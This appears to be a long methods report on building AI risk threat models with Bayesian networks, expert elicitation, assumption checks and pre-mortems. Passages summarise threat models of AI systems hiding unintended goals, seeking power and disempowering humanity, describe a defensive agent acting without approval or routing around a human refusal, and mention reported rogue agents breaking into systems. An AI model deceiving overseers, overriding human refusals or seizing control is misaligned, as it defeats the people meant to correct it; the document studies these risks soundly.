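*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, shows how far this method has developed in AI risk. It examines the thresholds at which AI companies promise extra safeguards against cyberattacks, and finds that many used words such as "meaningful" and "significant" without defining them and left the basis for comparison unclear. Under most of them, a model was either over the threshold or not, with no probability attached.

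They propose breaking a threshold into measurable variables and connecting these in a Bayesian network. Their worked example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or get people to open harmful files. Some boxes in the network describe the attack, such as how well the AI writes, and others describe defences, such as email filters. The arrows lead to a final box for whether an employee opens a malicious email.

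The evidence they collected for the boxes varies in how well it supports causal claims. In one experiment they cite, 54% of recipients clicked on messages from an automated AI system, about as many as for messages by human experts and far more than the 12% for ordinary phishing. This result bears directly on an arrow from the AI's abilities to the success of an attack. They also cite industry counts in which phishing attacks rose from about 275,000 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1.13 million in the second quarter of 2025. These counts are much weaker evidence about the effect of AI, because criminals had other reasons to send more messages and the period began more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

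The network is only an illustration and gives no estimate of risk. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a standard method for turning test results into probabilities, and they expect that filling in the boxes will take the most work. The final box is also not yet a harm a regulator would care about, since an employee who opens a malicious email may lose nothing.

Their suggestions for checking a network are more immediately useful to a small team. The team can check whether the arrows agree with what investigators know about the stages of real attacks, and look for important variables that are missing. It could also enter what people knew before a past incident and see whether the network would have made that incident look likely. The hospital team can do the first two checks before it has estimated any probabilities.

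### Merging the drafts

When everyone has finished, the facilitator lays the drafts side by side without names. The group compares the boxes first, because members may have used the same word for different events, and some disagreements about arrows disappear once the definitions match. The arrows that everyone drew can then go straight into a shared diagram. For each remaining arrow, someone who drew it explains what would change if the cause were removed, and someone who left it out explains why they think nothing would change.

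Voting is a quick but poor way to decide which arrows to keep. If four of six members overlook the arrow from A to C, a vote deletes it, even though the two who drew it may be the only ones who have seen an intruder evade a response team.

Voting can also produce a diagram that nobody drew. Suppose one member thinks ransom payments lead to better criminal tools, which lead to more intrusions. A second thinks better tools lead to more intrusions, which lead to more payments. A third thinks more intrusions lead to more payments, which lead to better tools. Each of the three arrows has two votes out of three, but together they form a loop, which a Bayesian network can't contain. Each member has probably seen part of a real feedback process, and they will only discover this by talking about it.

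If members still disagree about an arrow, the facilitator can draw it as a dashed line and record the reasons on both sides. The team can later calculate the result with and without the arrow, and may find that the disagreement hardly matters.

### BARD

Most software for Bayesian networks is designed for a single user who already understands them. A team led from Monash University in Australia built BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi) to let small groups without that background build a network together. A research agency of the US intelligence community funded the work because it wanted better structured techniques for intelligence analysts.

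Nicholson and colleagues divide the work into six steps:

1. Read the problem and list the main hypotheses and evidence.
2. Choose the variables and their possible states.
3. Draw the arrows.
4. Enter the probabilities.
5. Try out scenarios to see whether the network behaves sensibly.
6. Write a report.

At every step, members must work alone and publish an attempt before they can see anyone else's. They can then comment on one another's versions, copy parts they like, and return to earlier steps as often as they want. Members normally use pseudonyms and keep the same one throughout a problem, so that others can follow their reasoning from step to step. They can't message one another privately, so most of the discussion is visible to everyone.

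A facilitator produces a group version at each step, either by combining the members' work or by adopting one person's version whole. The facilitator may settle disagreements but should add as few new ideas as possible. If the facilitator drops out, the software can select the report the members rated highest.

BARD's designers dropped the separate rounds of a traditional Delphi process because waiting through several rounds at each of six steps would take far too long. They concede that some of the biases Delphi was meant to prevent may return when people see one another's work directly. BARD also divides any remaining probability evenly among the entries a member leaves blank, and a hurried team could mistake these default numbers for someone's judgement.

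### What the BARD experiments found

The researchers first tested the software on people working alone. In an experiment that Nicholson and colleagues summarise, 29 people used a solo version of BARD to work through three reasoning problems, while 30 others used ordinary office software and general advice on good reasoning. Markers scored each report against a list of correct answers and observations, without knowing which group had written it. The BARD users got 48% of the available points and the others got 32%. The difference was 0.8 standard deviations of the comparison group's scores (Glass's delta), which is usually considered large.

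The experiment closest to the work of a threat-modelling team tested only the drawing of causal diagrams. In Bolger, Nyberg and colleagues' *Improving the production and evaluation of structural models using a Delphi process*, people with a little training drew diagrams for two problems. They then rated six other diagrams for each problem on a seven-point scale and could revise their own. The researchers scored all the diagrams against a correct solution. Revised diagrams were better than first drafts (a medium effect), and the top-rated diagrams were better still (a large effect). Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020) report in *Individuals vs. BARD* that these effects ranged from 0.5 to 1.3.

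So people were better at recognising a good diagram than at repairing their own. This is more encouraging than the forecasting study described earlier, in which reading other people's reasons barely improved anyone's answers. Diagrams may be easier to learn from than written reasons because people can see which box or arrow they missed as soon as someone else draws it.

But the experiment was easier than real work in several ways. Participants picked their variables from a list and entered no probabilities. They thought the six diagrams came from their own group, but the researchers had selected them from earlier participants' work, so the success of the top-rated diagrams depended partly on how good the best of the six were. Each problem also had a correct answer. Bolger and colleagues suggest using both rating and revision, because rating can't produce a diagram better than the ones being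 rated. The hospital team could start from its top-rated draft and add the correct parts of the others.

In the main experiment, Korb and colleagues randomly assigned 198 people to 25 teams that used BARD and 58 people to work alone with Google's office software. Over five weeks, both groups worked on three problems, one of which involved a cyberattack. The BARD teams did better on all three, with effect sizes of 1.6, 2.2 and 1.4. On average, the teams got 41% of the available points and the individuals got 17%.

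These are very large effects, but the comparison can't show what caused them. The teams had more people, different software, different training and a report template. A fairer test would have included groups without BARD, but the researchers could not afford to add them. About half the participants in each condition dropped out, although 21 of the 25 teams lasted to the end because the researchers kept moving the remaining participants between teams.

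The experiment also leaves the value of group work uncertain. The BARD teams averaged 41%, below the 48% that individuals scored with the solo version. The effect was still about twice as large as in the solo experiment, which Korb and colleagues take as some evidence that collaboration helps, but it grew only because the comparison group did so much worse this time. The two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable, though, because the solo participants worked in a laboratory and could earn bonuses for good answers.

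The biggest limitation for threat modelling is that the problems gave participants every probability they needed. The researchers chose problems that suited Bayesian networks and had exact solutions. Korb and colleagues compare the network to a calculator, which makes no arithmetical mistakes when combining whatever numbers people enter. The experiments show that novices can learn to use a network in a few hours, but did not test whether a team can find the right pathways and sensible probabilities for an event that has never happened.

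### Mapping COVID-19 with doctors

In early 2020, medical specialists faced a problem more like the hospital team's. COVID-19 was new, large sets of patient data were not available, and early papers contradicted one another. Mascaro and colleagues set out to diagram how the infection damages the body, from the virus's arrival in the airways to organ failure. Thirty-five experts, most of them in Australia, spent a total of 126 hours with them, almost all of it on the arrows rather than the probabilities.

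Most of that time went into seven two-hour online workshops. The modellers considered BARD but chose ordinary video calls, which were easier for busy doctors. Coordinators who knew some medicine and some modelling translated between the two groups. A team working on AI risk will probably need such a coordinator too, since few hospital managers have ever seen a Bayesian network.

The modellers first tried to collect opinions through written surveys, but the doctors often felt that the answers depended on details the questions had left out, and conversation worked better. When two variables influenced each other, the modellers drew only one arrow, in a direction that avoided a loop and reflected the earlier, faster or stronger influence. They recorded some of these feedback loops in a dictionary that also defined every variable and cited research for the connections.

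The project began with four models, and none of them kept its original form. The modellers put aside a detailed model of the immune response because the experts disagreed too much and the planned practical tools might not need that detail. The two main published models leave out factors such as age and vaccination, which strongly affect how ill people become, because the experts could not say exactly where the arrows for those factors should go.

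The workshops began with a diagram that the modellers had prepared from the medical literature, rather than with private drafts as in BARD. The modellers asked the doctors to criticise and extend it. This saved time but may have steered the doctors towards the modellers' first ideas. The project had no comparison group, so nobody knows whether independent drafts would have produced a different diagram.

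To check the results, the modellers showed each diagram to more experts, one at a time. Ten of the 11 meetings to review a workshop's model involved someone who had not helped build it. The reviewers' agreement is reassuring, but they too were looking at a finished diagram, and people accept an arrow more easily than they notice a missing one. The hospital team could make this check stricter by asking an outside investigator to sketch the attack before seeing the team's version.

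## Growing one pathway into a large map of AI risk

The hospital diagram has four boxes and covers one way of losing $1 billion. A regulator who asks about all AI-enabled attacks needs many more pathways, through banks, power companies and other suppliers. Someone assessing AI risk as a whole also needs pathways that don't involve criminals. Nobody can check a map of several hundred boxes at a glance, so the team has to divide it into parts and decide who may change each part.

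### Modules, shared boxes and editing rights

A module is a group of boxes that appears as a single box on the overview. The box for the intrusion (B) might open to show how criminals choose a supplier, get in and avoid notice. The hospital manager can ignore those details while the security specialist works on them. Opening a box gives the team more to check, so it is worth doing only if members disagree about what happens inside it or if a proposed safeguard acts there.

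Dividing a map into modules can leave out arrows that run between them. Suppose one group models the intrusion and another models the defenders' response, and the only link between them is whether an intrusion happened. The arrow from the agent to the failure of containment (A to C) is then lost, because neither group is responsible for it. Someone has to check each pair of modules for anything else in one that could influence the other.

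Several pathways may also pass through the same event. If the agent could help criminals attack both hospitals and banks, box A should appear once, with arrows to both. Suppose the criminals have a 20% chance of getting the agent. If they get it, each attack has a 50% chance of causing a large loss, and without it neither attack can cause one. Each loss then has a 10% probability. Treating the pathways as independent gives a 1% chance of both losses in the same year. With a shared box, the chance is 5% (20% × 50% × 50%) if nothing else links the attacks, and the chance of at least one loss is 15% instead of 19%.

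Shared boxes need stricter editing rules than other boxes. The security specialist can rearrange the inside of the intrusion module as long as box B keeps its definition. But if someone changes "at least two criminal groups" in box A to "at least one", the meaning of every pathway through A changes, so everyone who uses the box should agree first. It also helps to have one editor who joins the parts and records the date and reason for each change.

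### The Cottier and Shah map

*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah (2019), was an early attempt to map arguments about AI risk. Cottier and Shah wanted to help researchers find the source of their disagreements about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to reliably do what its overseer intends.

The notes to the diagram list 15 hypotheses, each phrased as a question. For example, can current machine-learning methods reach human-level ability just by growing larger? Will the first AI system at that level behave like a single agent pursuing goals? Could small problems accumulate into a catastrophe as AI gains influence? Arrows, some marked "yes", "no" or "defer", lead from these questions to other hypotheses, disaster scenarios and research approaches.

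The map contains no probabilities, and its arrows stand for evidence or loose relations, not causes. It also leaves out deliberate misuse and most questions about how companies and governments will behave. When a reader asked about one arrow, Cottier and Shah's side replied that another possible connection was too weak for the diagram's "clutter budget". Omitting weak connections is sensible in an aid to discussion, but readers can't tell whether a missing arrow is a claim that no connection exists or was left out to save space.

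In October 2021 another reader listed several arrows that seemed to be missing. The reader had started rebuilding the map as a Bayesian network, but stopped to ask whether anyone still used the map or had a newer version. By then Cottier had joined a larger project to extend the map.

### Modeling Transformative AI Risks

That project, known as MTAIR, published an introduction to its work in August 2021. Its leaders were Daniel Eth of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, David Manheim, and Aryeh Englander of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. The laboratory funded the first year, and volunteers did much of the work.

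Different members built the modules from published research and outside comments, and Eth led the effort to combine them. The overview started with inputs such as progress in computer hardware, then covered the routes by which AI might reach human level and how suddenly that might happen. It ended with two kinds of catastrophe. In one, a misaligned AI system or a coalition gains decisive power over everyone else. In the other, people gradually lose control. Separate modules covered research that might prevent these outcomes.

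An arrow in this map meant that information about one box should change the estimate for another, whether or not the first caused the second. The team acknowledged that this was not strictly a causal model. Such a map can combine probabilities, but it can't reliably show what a safeguard would change, because changing something that is only an indicator doesn't affect what it indicates.

The first version had no numbers. The team planned to collect estimates from experts and run them through the map, but saw that experts did not agree on what the terms meant. So it designed an exercise in which people sort cards with AI safety terms into groups and explain their choices. The team tried the exercise internally first.

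MTAIR eventually put numbers on a much smaller model. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023) turns a single argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith into an interactive calculation. The argument has six steps, from people becoming able to build AI systems that plan and understand power, to those systems permanently disempowering humanity. According to the article, merging several arguments is hard because they often use incompatible concepts, and because they share assumptions and so shouldn't be counted as separate support. Experts also gave very different answers to the same question, such as 15% and 80%, so the model represents the spread among experts separately from the uncertainty about the outcome.

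Carlsmith's argument did not cover all the scenarios people had in mind. One of its steps requires AI systems to cause more than $1 trillion of damage. At a later workshop on the model, participants pointed out that a system which gained power quietly and legally might not cause that much damage. They also wanted the model to cover catastrophes in which no AI system seeks power.

Meyer (2025), in the master's thesis *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, proposes reducing the labour by using AI systems to extract models of this kind from written arguments. According to the thesis chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, Carlsmith spent months building one by hand. Faster extraction would let a team compare many more arguments, but it would not make the arguments' concepts more compatible.

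### The DeepMind team's review

In November 2022 the safety team at DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, sorted the growing number of threat models by cause and path instead of joining them into one diagram. The team considered only existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, and only from AI systems whose goals differ from what their designers intended.

Its *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022) summarises each threat model and lists its strengths and weaknesses. Many of the summaries follow a division that Shah recommends in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*. A development model describes how people build the powerful AI system, and a risk model describes how that system leads to catastrophe. Carlsmith's argument, for instance, lacks a development model, and the reviewers thought this made it harder to derive concrete research questions from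 it.

The companion post, *Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022), arranges the threat models in a grid by technical cause and path to catastrophe. The technical causes are specification gaming, in which people reward the wrong behaviour during training, and goal misgeneralization, in which the system stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. The path to catastrophe runs either through a system that seeks power or through complicated interactions between systems that society can't easily stop using.

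Five of the threat models fell into the same cell, which combined both technical causes with a system that seeks power. Two cells contained only question marks because the team had found no threat model that led from goal misgeneralization to catastrophe through interacting systems. A grid is useful for finding missing pathways because, unlike a list of threat models, it also shows combinations that nobody has written about, though some of them may turn out to be impossible.

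The team then asked which threat model would most likely explain a catastrophe if one happened. It chose a scenario in which a large model, trained partly on human feedback, learns to pursue unintended goals and hides them, while important people fail to understand the warning signs. Because the team assumed a catastrophe, its answer doesn't indicate how likely one is.

One team member later wrote that they still endorsed the grid and this consensus, but were unsure how likely the deception step was in language models. *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk* (2023) calls the classification inadequate because it blurs differences between the technical causes in some of the models. Any grid has this problem, since putting five arguments in one cell means ignoring their differences.

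### Splitting scenarios into atomic claims

The Compact Institute, a policy organisation, began publishing its Causal Power project in August 2026. The project works with long written scenarios about the future of AI. *AI 2027* has two endings, a race and a slowdown. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, people lose influence as institutions come to depend on AI instead of human labour. Each scenario mixes claims about technology, economics and politics in a single story, which makes it hard to find where two scenarios diverge.

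The project splits each story into atomic claims, the smallest statements that someone could dispute on their own. If a reader could accept one half of a statement and reject the other, it needs splitting again. The project's main example is "humans remain in the loop", which it divides into five claims.

For example, suppose the hospitals' supplier defends its network with an AI agent that can disconnect hospitals to stop an intrusion. The supplier assures everyone that humans remain in the loop.

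| Atomic claim | How it could be false at the supplier |
|---|---|
| A person has a place in the chain of decisions | At night the agent acts without asking anyone |
| That person gets the information needed to judge the decision | The duty officer sees a request for approval but not which hospitals would lose service |
| The person has time to act before the decision takes effect | The agent waits ten seconds for an answer and then goes ahead |
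| The person has the authority to refuse | Only a director can overrule the agent |
| A refusal makes a difference | The agent finds another way to disconnect the same hospitals |

Two team members who disagree about the original phrase may find that they agree on four of these claims and disagree about the ten seconds. Splitting the phrase also shows what each remedy would do. For example, a longer wait would give the officer more time but no extra information.

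All five claims must be true for the officer to have real control. Someone who gives each claim a 90% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give the whole phrase 59%. Multiplying five estimates made without that assumption would give the wrong answer because the claims are related. For example, an officer with ten seconds to decide probably hasn't read the information either.

The project also asks for claims that someone can check later. It would replace "AI can replace most human workers" with a question about whether, before 2030, an AI system will complete more than 80% of a named set of tasks that take human experts over a week. At the supplier, "has time to act" could become "the agent waited at least five minutes for an answer in 95% of cases", which someone could check using only the agent's records.

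Once two scenarios are in this form, the project looks for the claim at which they diverge, known as a crux. Its first example compares *Gradual Disempowerment* with *AI as Normal Technology*, in which society adopts AI more slowly than the technology improves. The project identifies the crux as "Defensive AI becomes stronger than offensive AI over time." But its explanation is that adoption lags in one scenario and competition speeds it up in the other, so the speed of adoption looks like a better candidate for the crux. The published claim also isn't atomic, since defence could gain the advantage against computer intrusions and lose it against biological weapons.

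A single scenario can also contain a crux. In *AI 2027*, the limits on training new AI systems depend on whether the United States and China reach a deal. The project treats the two outcomes as versions of one model because they change the model's settings but not its causal structure.

Keeping the scenarios separate avoids some of the difficulty MTAIR had in merging incompatible arguments. A policy team can also test a proposal against each scenario. For example, a plan to put advanced AI under government ownership assumes that a few organisations hold most of the capability and equipment, so it would work badly in a scenario where these are spread across thousands of companies.

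The published maps are illustrations and don't include probabilities. The Compact Institute plans to develop four or five full models with the people who wrote the scenarios, and to connect the models to forecasting questions through Radiant, a tool from the forecasting organisation Metaculus. It acknowledges that deciding where to stop splitting takes judgement and that a clean diagram can suggest more certainty than the evidence supports. Finding a crux helps people see where they disagree, but it may not end the disagreement.

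### A systematic search for hazards

Splitting existing scenarios can't reveal a danger that nobody has written about. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment instead start from a list of features that an AI system might have and ask how each could lead to harm (*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, 2025). This is the engineering-based framework that Jackson and colleagues describe.

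The list has four main categories. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge is what it knows about subjects such as biology or computer security. Affordances are the connections and surroundings that let it act, such as internet access. Impact domains are the parts of the world that could suffer, including individuals, society and the natural environment. Each category divides into finer levels, five in all, down to individual hazards. The lowest level contains only examples, so assessors have to add hazards specific to their system.

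Assessors treat each feature on the list in turn as the bottleneck. They hold the others fixed and ask what would become possible if this one reached its highest plausible level. They also consider harm from competence, when a system succeeds at something people don't want, and from incompetence, when it fails at something they do want. In more thorough assessments, they also examine pairs of features, since wide knowledge of computer security may matter little until the system has privileged access to a network.

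The question about incompetence would reveal a pathway the hospital team has missed. The supplier's defensive agent might mistake ordinary traffic for an intrusion and disconnect hundreds of hospitals. The losses could be just as large, and keeping AI agents away from criminals would not prevent them, because no criminals would be involved.

For each pathway, assessors choose one of six levels of severity and one of nine levels of likelihood. The likelihood levels are roughly powers of ten. The highest covers probabilities between one in two and one in ten, and the lowest covers those below one in a trillion. A table then converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer broad bands to exact probabilities, which would suggest false precision about unprecedented events. Assessors must also record how sensitive the result is to their assumptions.

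If assessors disagree, they compare their reasoning, and the final result keeps the highest estimate that still seems justified. The summary likewise shows the highest risk level in each group of features, so that an average doesn't hide a serious danger. Taking the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to overstate the risk of a single pathway, especially with more assessors. But showing only the highest pathway understates the combined risk, because it ignores how many others there are. Ten unrelated pathways, each with a one in 1,000 chance of causing a similar harm, have a combined chance of about one in 100. That belongs in a higher likelihood band, but the summary would look the same as if there were only one pathway. A separate table counts the scenarios at each level, and readers should check it before comparing two systems.

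The spreadsheet that implements the method was still in early user testing when the paper appeared. Specialists in other high-risk fields commented on drafts and liked how the method breaks up complex scenarios, but the paper reports no test of whether assessors find more real hazards with it than without it. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that the examples may anchor assessors and discourage them from imagining anything unusual. A thorough assessment also takes a lot of time and expertise, which a small team may not have.

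### Six risks in one format

A smaller team could begin with sketches of several risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six widely discussed risks in the same format. Each description includes a hazard (a possible source of harm), an event that releases it, a consequence, and a flowchart of one example.

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
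|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A model with relevant capabilities | Release of a harmful agent | Mass injury and death |
| Cyberattack | A model with offensive capabilities | An attack | Damage to infrastructure, supply chains or international relations |
| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI system | The system makes biological weapons and drones | Human extinction |
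| Gradual loss of control | AI systems with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | Humans lose autonomy |
| Environmental harm | Data centres that use a lot of energy | Greater use of carbon-intensive energy | Environmental damage |
| Geopolitical conflict | An unstable international situation | Almost any trigger | War |

The common format makes it easier to see where safeguards could act. For a biological attack, a developer can limit the model's capabilities, and governments can prepare for a pandemic. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI's general usefulness, which is why people want it, so most safeguards have to come later, when society decides how to use AI.

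The format fits some risks poorly. Environmental damage builds up without a single event, and a team can't monitor for "almost any trigger". The flowchart for sudden loss of control comes from a work of fiction, because writers on that risk seldom describe the physical steps.

Chin also classifies each risk along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether one AI system or several cause it, and whether the damage spreads to outsiders. Like the DeepMind grid, these dimensions can help a team find gaps. None of the six risks comes mainly from an AI system's incompetence, so a team that copied them would again miss the defensive agent that disconnects hospitals by mistake. Chin presents the six as illustrations, not a complete list, and gives no probabilities.

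### Coverage against detail

A team with limited time can draw many pathways roughly or a few carefully. If it leaves pathways out, its total is a lower bound on the risk, provided it hasn't overestimated the ones it included. Carlsmith used a six-step pathway to estimate a 5% probability of existential catastrophe by 2070. The *Threat Model Literature Review* explains that scenarios missing one of those steps could still end in catastrophe, so Carlsmith would raise the overall figure by a couple of percentage points.

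The same review suggests that long chains may also push estimates down because people rarely feel able to give a probability close to 100%. If a pathway has ten steps and each is 99% likely given the ones before, the whole pathway is about 90% likely. A cautious expert who says 95% for every step would get 60%, even though no single estimate looks unreasonable.

Detail does have advantages. Jakub Krys reports that experts in elicitation workshops found narrow questions easier to think about and agree on. Krys is less sure that this benefit remains when modellers combine the answers, a step in which errors can compound. If experts overestimate each of ten steps by a factor of 1.5, the product is too high by a factor of nearly 60. Errors in different directions partly cancel, but people from the same field often share a bias.

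A detailed map can hide this weakness because it looks thoroughly researched. It may give a probability of 3.7% based on 200 judgements that nobody could defend to within a factor of two. Experiments on incomplete fault trees have found that readers tend not to notice what a diagram omits, and a crowded diagram gives them little reason to look for omissions.

Nobody can model every possible attack, so one compromise is to model a sample. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* divides the risk into distinct scenarios and chooses representative ones that capture the most significant risks. The sum of their risks is a lower bound if each scenario represents only itself. If each represents a family of similar attacks, the sum could be too high or too low, depending on how typical the chosen scenarios are.

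Wisakanto and colleagues favour breadth and would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Breadth suits the regulator, who is asking about a limit, better than the health ministry, which is choosing between safeguards.

The hospital team can start with a broad, shallow map and add detail only where it could change the advice. It should also draw a box for losses through pathways it hasn't identified, with an arrow to D and a rough probability range. The range will be partly guesswork, but leaving the box out amounts to giving those pathways a probability of zero.

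## Checking the assumptions under the diagram

Every arrow in the hospital diagram, and every arrow the team left out, depends on assumptions the team has taken for granted. A key-assumptions check makes these explicit. It takes an hour or two, and a team can do it after merging its drafts and again before publishing anything.

The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a manual of structured techniques for intelligence analysts, sets out four steps:

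1. Write down the current judgement where everyone can see it.
2. List everything, stated or unstated, that must be true for the judgement to hold.
3. Challenge each item by asking why it must be true and whether it would hold under all conditions.
4. Keep only the items the judgement really needs, and ask what information would undermine them.

Many analysts then sort the remaining assumptions into those that are solid, those that hold only with qualifications, and those that have no real support. IrregularChat Wiki's *Key Assumptions Check* credits this step to a 2015 book by Beebe and Pherson. Product on Purpose's *Key Assumptions Check / Assumption Mapping* adds that analysts should keep the unsupported assumptions on the list and treat them as key uncertainties.

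Another online guide, also called *Key Assumptions Check*, illustrates the method with the sniper attacks around Washington in 2002. Investigators began by looking for a lone white man with military training who drove a white van, and none of these five assumptions was certain. A credible eyewitness had reported the van, but the Washington suburbs had more than 70,000 registered white vans. The sniper turned out to be a Black man with an accomplice and a blue Chevrolet. The weak assumptions are easy to pick out now that everyone knows the answer. A check at the time could have helped the police see which assumptions to doubt, but it could not have identified the sniper.

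### Five assumptions in the hospital case

Suppose the hospital team judges that releasing the agent in January would noticeably raise the chance of a loss above $1 billion by the end of the year. Suppose also that the members cut a long list of assumptions to five.

| Assumption | What it supports | When it would fail | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals can't get an equally good agent elsewhere this year | Arrow from A to B | Another developer releases a comparable model that anyone can download | Unsupported |
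| Criminals who could break into the supplier would want to | Arrow from A to B | Other targets pay better, or gangs fear the police response to an attack on hospitals | Qualified |
| Intruders gain more from AI agents than the supplier's defenders do | Arrow from A to C | The supplier gets an agent that can isolate intruders as fast as they move | Qualified |
| Hospitals can't switch to another supplier within a month | Arrow from C to D | A second supplier agrees to take over in an emergency | Solid |
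| An intrusion contained within three days can't cause $1 billion in losses | No arrow from B to D | Hospitals shut down their own systems for weeks as a precaution | Qualified |

The first assumption may have been true when the team began work but could be false by the time it reports. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper says that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by about six months. On that estimate, criminals could have a substitute for the agent by July.

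The team could easily overlook how much the benefit of withholding an AI agent depends on whether criminals could find a substitute. Suppose the yearly chance of an intrusion is 4% if criminals have a capable agent and 2% if they don't. If no other agent is good enough, withholding this one lowers the chance to 2%. If most criminals could find a substitute, withholding it might lower the chance only to 3.8%. The chance after release is 4% in both cases, so members who look only at that figure won't notice that their advice depends on whether substitutes are available.

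For each item, the team should ask how the advice would change if the assumption were false. Jackson and colleagues suggest a similar test for numbers, in which errors in an input matter less if a large change in that input barely changes the result. The team should spend another day on a qualified assumption that could reverse the advice before working on an unsupported one that makes no difference to it.

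The assumption about defenders needs a date as well as a rating, because attackers may have the advantage now and lose it within months. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current risk models represent one attack against one assumed set of defences, although attackers and defenders both adapt, during an attack and from month to month.

A language model can help write a first draft of the list. According to *Key Assumptions Check*, Scott Roberts used GPT-4 to identify about 30 assumptions "of varying quality" in a finished intelligence report on North Korean IT workers. The program fed the report to the model in pieces, so the model often missed evidence elsewhere in the text. Newer models can process a whole report at once, which should reduce this problem. The team would still have to decide which assumptions its judgement depends on.

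### Why people overlook missing branches

A missing pathway is harder to notice than a weak arrow. Anyone who looks at the diagram can see a weak arrow and ask what supports it, but readers have to think of a missing pathway unaided, while looking at a page full of other pathways.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, measured how bad people are at noticing what a diagram leaves out. They used a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The full tree had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cases of a car that wouldn't start and divided them among the branches. Other participants did the same using a tree with three branches removed. If they noticed the gap, they should have assigned the cases from those branches to "all other problems".

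When branches were removed from the tree, people left most of the missing cases out of "all other problems". With the full tree, people without special knowledge of cars put 8% of cases in that category. Without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, that share should have risen to about 47%, but people gave it only 14%. Professional mechanics did better, but they still gave it 22% when the answers for the full tree implied 44%, even though they certainly knew that ignition systems fail.

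*Fault Trees* also reports that a branch seemed more important when the researchers presented it as two separate branches. If a diagram shows the AI pathways in detail and puts every other cause in a single box, readers will probably overestimate how much of the danger comes from AI. The hospital team can guard against this by splitting the non-AI causes about as finely as the AI pathways, at least while it estimates how much each contributes.

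The experiment doesn't show how large the error would be in a threat model. Participants had to distribute exactly 100 failures, so putting too few under "all other problems" inflated the other branches. The hospital team is instead estimating how likely the loss is. If it forgets a pathway, it doesn't have to raise its estimates for the others, so its total will be too low.

Psychologists have also disagreed about why people make this mistake. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the same underestimate. The simplest is that the missing causes don't come to mind. People may also be unsure what each branch covers, and count a faulty starter under "battery" because no better place is left. If so, they haven't forgotten the starter, and the original result partly reflects vague labels. Or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included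 everything important. Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the tree's cover story was, and separately had people come up with causes themselves.

A small team can guard against all three by asking outside reviewers to list causes before they see the diagram, writing a definition for each box, and saying plainly in presentations that the diagram is incomplete. The team should also add a sixth assumption to its list, that no pathway outside the diagram adds much to the risk, and rate it unsupported until someone has seriously tried to refute it.

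### Starting from the disaster

One way to make that attempt is a pre-mortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein developed for testing plans. Group members assume their plan has already failed and explain why. For a threat model, they assume instead that the harm has happened.

The hospital team's facilitator might say, "It is 31 December. Losses have passed $1 billion, and it didn't happen the way we drew it." Each member spends a few minutes alone writing down explanations. The facilitator then goes round the table collecting one explanation at a time, and nobody may criticise an idea until all of them have been collected. The exercise takes 20 to 30 minutes. The team then goes back to its diagram and decides what to add.

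The wording is meant to make doubts easier to voice. If the facilitator announces that the diagram was wrong, everyone has to explain why, whereas a member who is asked whether it might be wrong can say "probably not" and move on. The announcement also lets a junior member give a reason without seeming to attack senior colleagues' work.

A team member may remember the news, reported by the Harvard Gazette, that in 2026 AI agents belonging to four large developers, including OpenAI and Google, went rogue and broke into hundreds of company and government systems in the United States and Australia. The hospital diagram begins with criminal groups, so it has no pathway in which an AI company's own agent breaks into the supplier without a criminal asking it to. The team would have to add this as a new cause of B, because keeping agents away from criminals would not prevent it.

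### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

Researchers can also carry out a much longer pre-mortem. In October 2026, Casper and three co-authors published the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which covers cyber, biological and chemical attacks. They ask which mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to the first such attack, and end with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how it may occur.

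In the study, a terrorist incident counts as major if it passes the casualty or damage thresholds in California's SB 53. The hospital case would fall outside the study if the criminals only wanted ransoms.

Casper expects the AI model in such an attack to be either open-weight or closed with poor safeguards. The developer of a closed model controls all access to it, and can filter requests and watch for suspicious users. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, they can remove its safeguards. For the hospital team, these are two ways for criminals to reach box A, and stricter checks on who can use a closed agent would block only the closed-model route.

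Casper's pre-mortem includes predictions that could turn out to be false, which is unusual and useful. For example, Casper's expectation would be wrong if the first major attack involved a closed model with excellent safeguards. But nobody can test these predictions until an attack happens. The method also can't show how likely an attack is, because it starts by assuming one. Casper's reasons for believing that "something's eventually going to happen" are separate from the pre-mortem: open models keep catching up with closed ones, and dangerous capabilities tend to spread. Casper sees credible risks within months or a year or two, if not already, and is more certain about cyberattacks than about biological and chemical attacks, where there is less open research and no major incident has occurred.

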